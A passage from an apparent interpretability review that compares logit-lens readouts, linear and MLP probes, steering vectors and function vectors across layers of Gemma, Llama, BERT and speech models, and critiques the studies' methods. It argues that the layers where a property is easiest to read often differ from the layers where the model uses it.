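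In the 26-layer Gemma-2-2B, the logit lens scored zero up to layer 15 for all five kinds of prompt. For sums such as "2 + 5 =", the MLP version scored 88% at layer 18, while the logit lens still scored zero. By layer 23, the MLP version scored 89% and the logit lens 69%.

| Prompts | MLP version passes 50% | Logit lens passes 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Sequences ("Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday,") | Layer 1 | Layer 19 |
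| Geography | Layer 7 | Layer 22 |
| Arithmetic | Layer 11 | Layer 21 |
| Word changes ("The opposite of hot is") | Layer 19 | Layer 18 |
| Analogies | Layer 20 | Layer 17 |

Billa interprets the first three rows as genuine nonlinear encoding in early layers, but the logit lens is a single fixed linear map, and a property can be linearly accessible along directions that this map ignores. Billa also trained ordinary linear probes, which were more than 93% accurate at every layer, but if they separated the same groups of prompts as the steering experiment, always answering "other" would have been right 88% to 99% of the time. A learned linear correction to the logit lens moved the first appearance of the answers only two to five layers earlier, but Billa trained it on general text, not on these answers. The fair comparison would replace the MLP with a linear map trained on the same prompts.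 Without it, the gap shows only that the answer is not yet in the form that the unembedding reads.

The logit lens was a good guide to steering. Across layers, its score correlated at 0.72 to 0.87 with how much steering raised the probability of the target token. Both quantities increase with depth, but the pooled correlation was still 0.51 after Billa controlled for layer number. For sequences, steering at the layer where the trained probe was most accurate raised the target's probability by 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer.

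This success is unsurprising because Billa measured steering by the probability of one next token, and the logit lens measures how strongly a layer already points to that token. A vector added near the end passes almost directly to the unembedding. The result therefore applies to the model's answers and gives little evidence about the properties it uses to reach them.

### Function vectors

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, steered which task the model performs instead of which answer it gives. A *function vector* is the average activation on prompts that include worked examples of a task, such as naming capitals, minus the average on prompts without examples. Nadaf added these vectors at the last token of new prompts without examples, using 12 tasks and six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

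Only 3 of the 72 combinations of task and model had the layers Nadaf expected to find, where the logit lens could read the answer but steering failed. In 10 others, steering worked although the correct answer almost never appeared among the logit lens's top ten tokens at any layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, adding the vector for capitals at layer 4 produced the right capital 88% of the time, while the logit lens peaked at 5.6%, at the last layer. Steering generally worked best in early layers, often between 2 and 8, and answers became readable about 10 to 25 layers later.

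Nadaf trained MLP probes on the unsteered activations to find out whether the answers were present in nonlinear form, and tested them on new inputs, with shuffled labels as a control. The probes recovered answers in 5 of the 10 cases. Capitals in Llama were easiest to recover at layer 2 of 32, where 40% of the answers were in the probe's top ten. The first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B was easiest to recover at layer 38 of 42, where the figure was 91%. The probes scored 82% to 88% on the colours of objects in all six models, but so did probes with shuffled labels, because the list of colours is short.

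These five cases do not establish nonlinear encoding, because Nadaf, like Billa, did not train a linear probe for comparison. The other five also do not show that steering works through something no decoder can find. The probes tested for the answer, "Paris", but the vector supplied the instruction to name a capital, which would be expected to take effect before the answer exists. Whether a linear probe could have read the *task* at layer 4 remains untested, but some linear trace of it must be there, because the function vector is itself a difference between two averages.

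The two steering studies are therefore compatible. A direction that controls what later layers compute has to be added before those layers, while one that represents the result works best when added close to the output.

### Readable layers and used layers

The layer with the best probe is sometimes close to the layer where an intervention has the most effect, but the two can be far apart, so linear accessibility does not reliably show where a model uses a property. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (2026) probed and steered speech models. For a speaker's age in HuBERT, the best layer was 13 for the probe and 12 for steering. But for a speaker's gender in Whisper, the best layer was 9 for the probe and 23 for steering, and across layers the correlation between probe accuracy and the benefit of steering was zero.

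The layers where a property is easiest to read don't always match the layers where changing it most affects predictions, and the mismatch can go in either direction. In every pretrained model that Jiang tested, the best layer for reading a property came several layers after the one where erasing it did the most damage. When BERT predicted masked words, Elazar and colleagues found that erasing part of speech did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read it accurately only in the later layers. When the words were not masked, probes could read it at every layer, and the damage peaked at layer 11. In Othello-GPT, the board state was still readable in the last two layers, where changing it no longer affected the predictions.

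We would expect a property to remain readable in late layers that no longer use it, because the residual stream keeps it after the last component has read it. When the model uses a property in early layers where probes read it poorly, a partial signal may already be enough for the next layer. Interventions also measure use imperfectly, because later layers can undo an edit. In *Stories in Space* (2026), the effect of steering a single layer, chosen because probes did well there, faded within a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged, but the effect of steering a range of layers carried through to the output.

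Models therefore often use a property at different layers from those where it is most linearly accessible. A probe curve that rises with depth shows that the property is becoming easier to decode linearly, but the model may have finished using it before the curve peaks.
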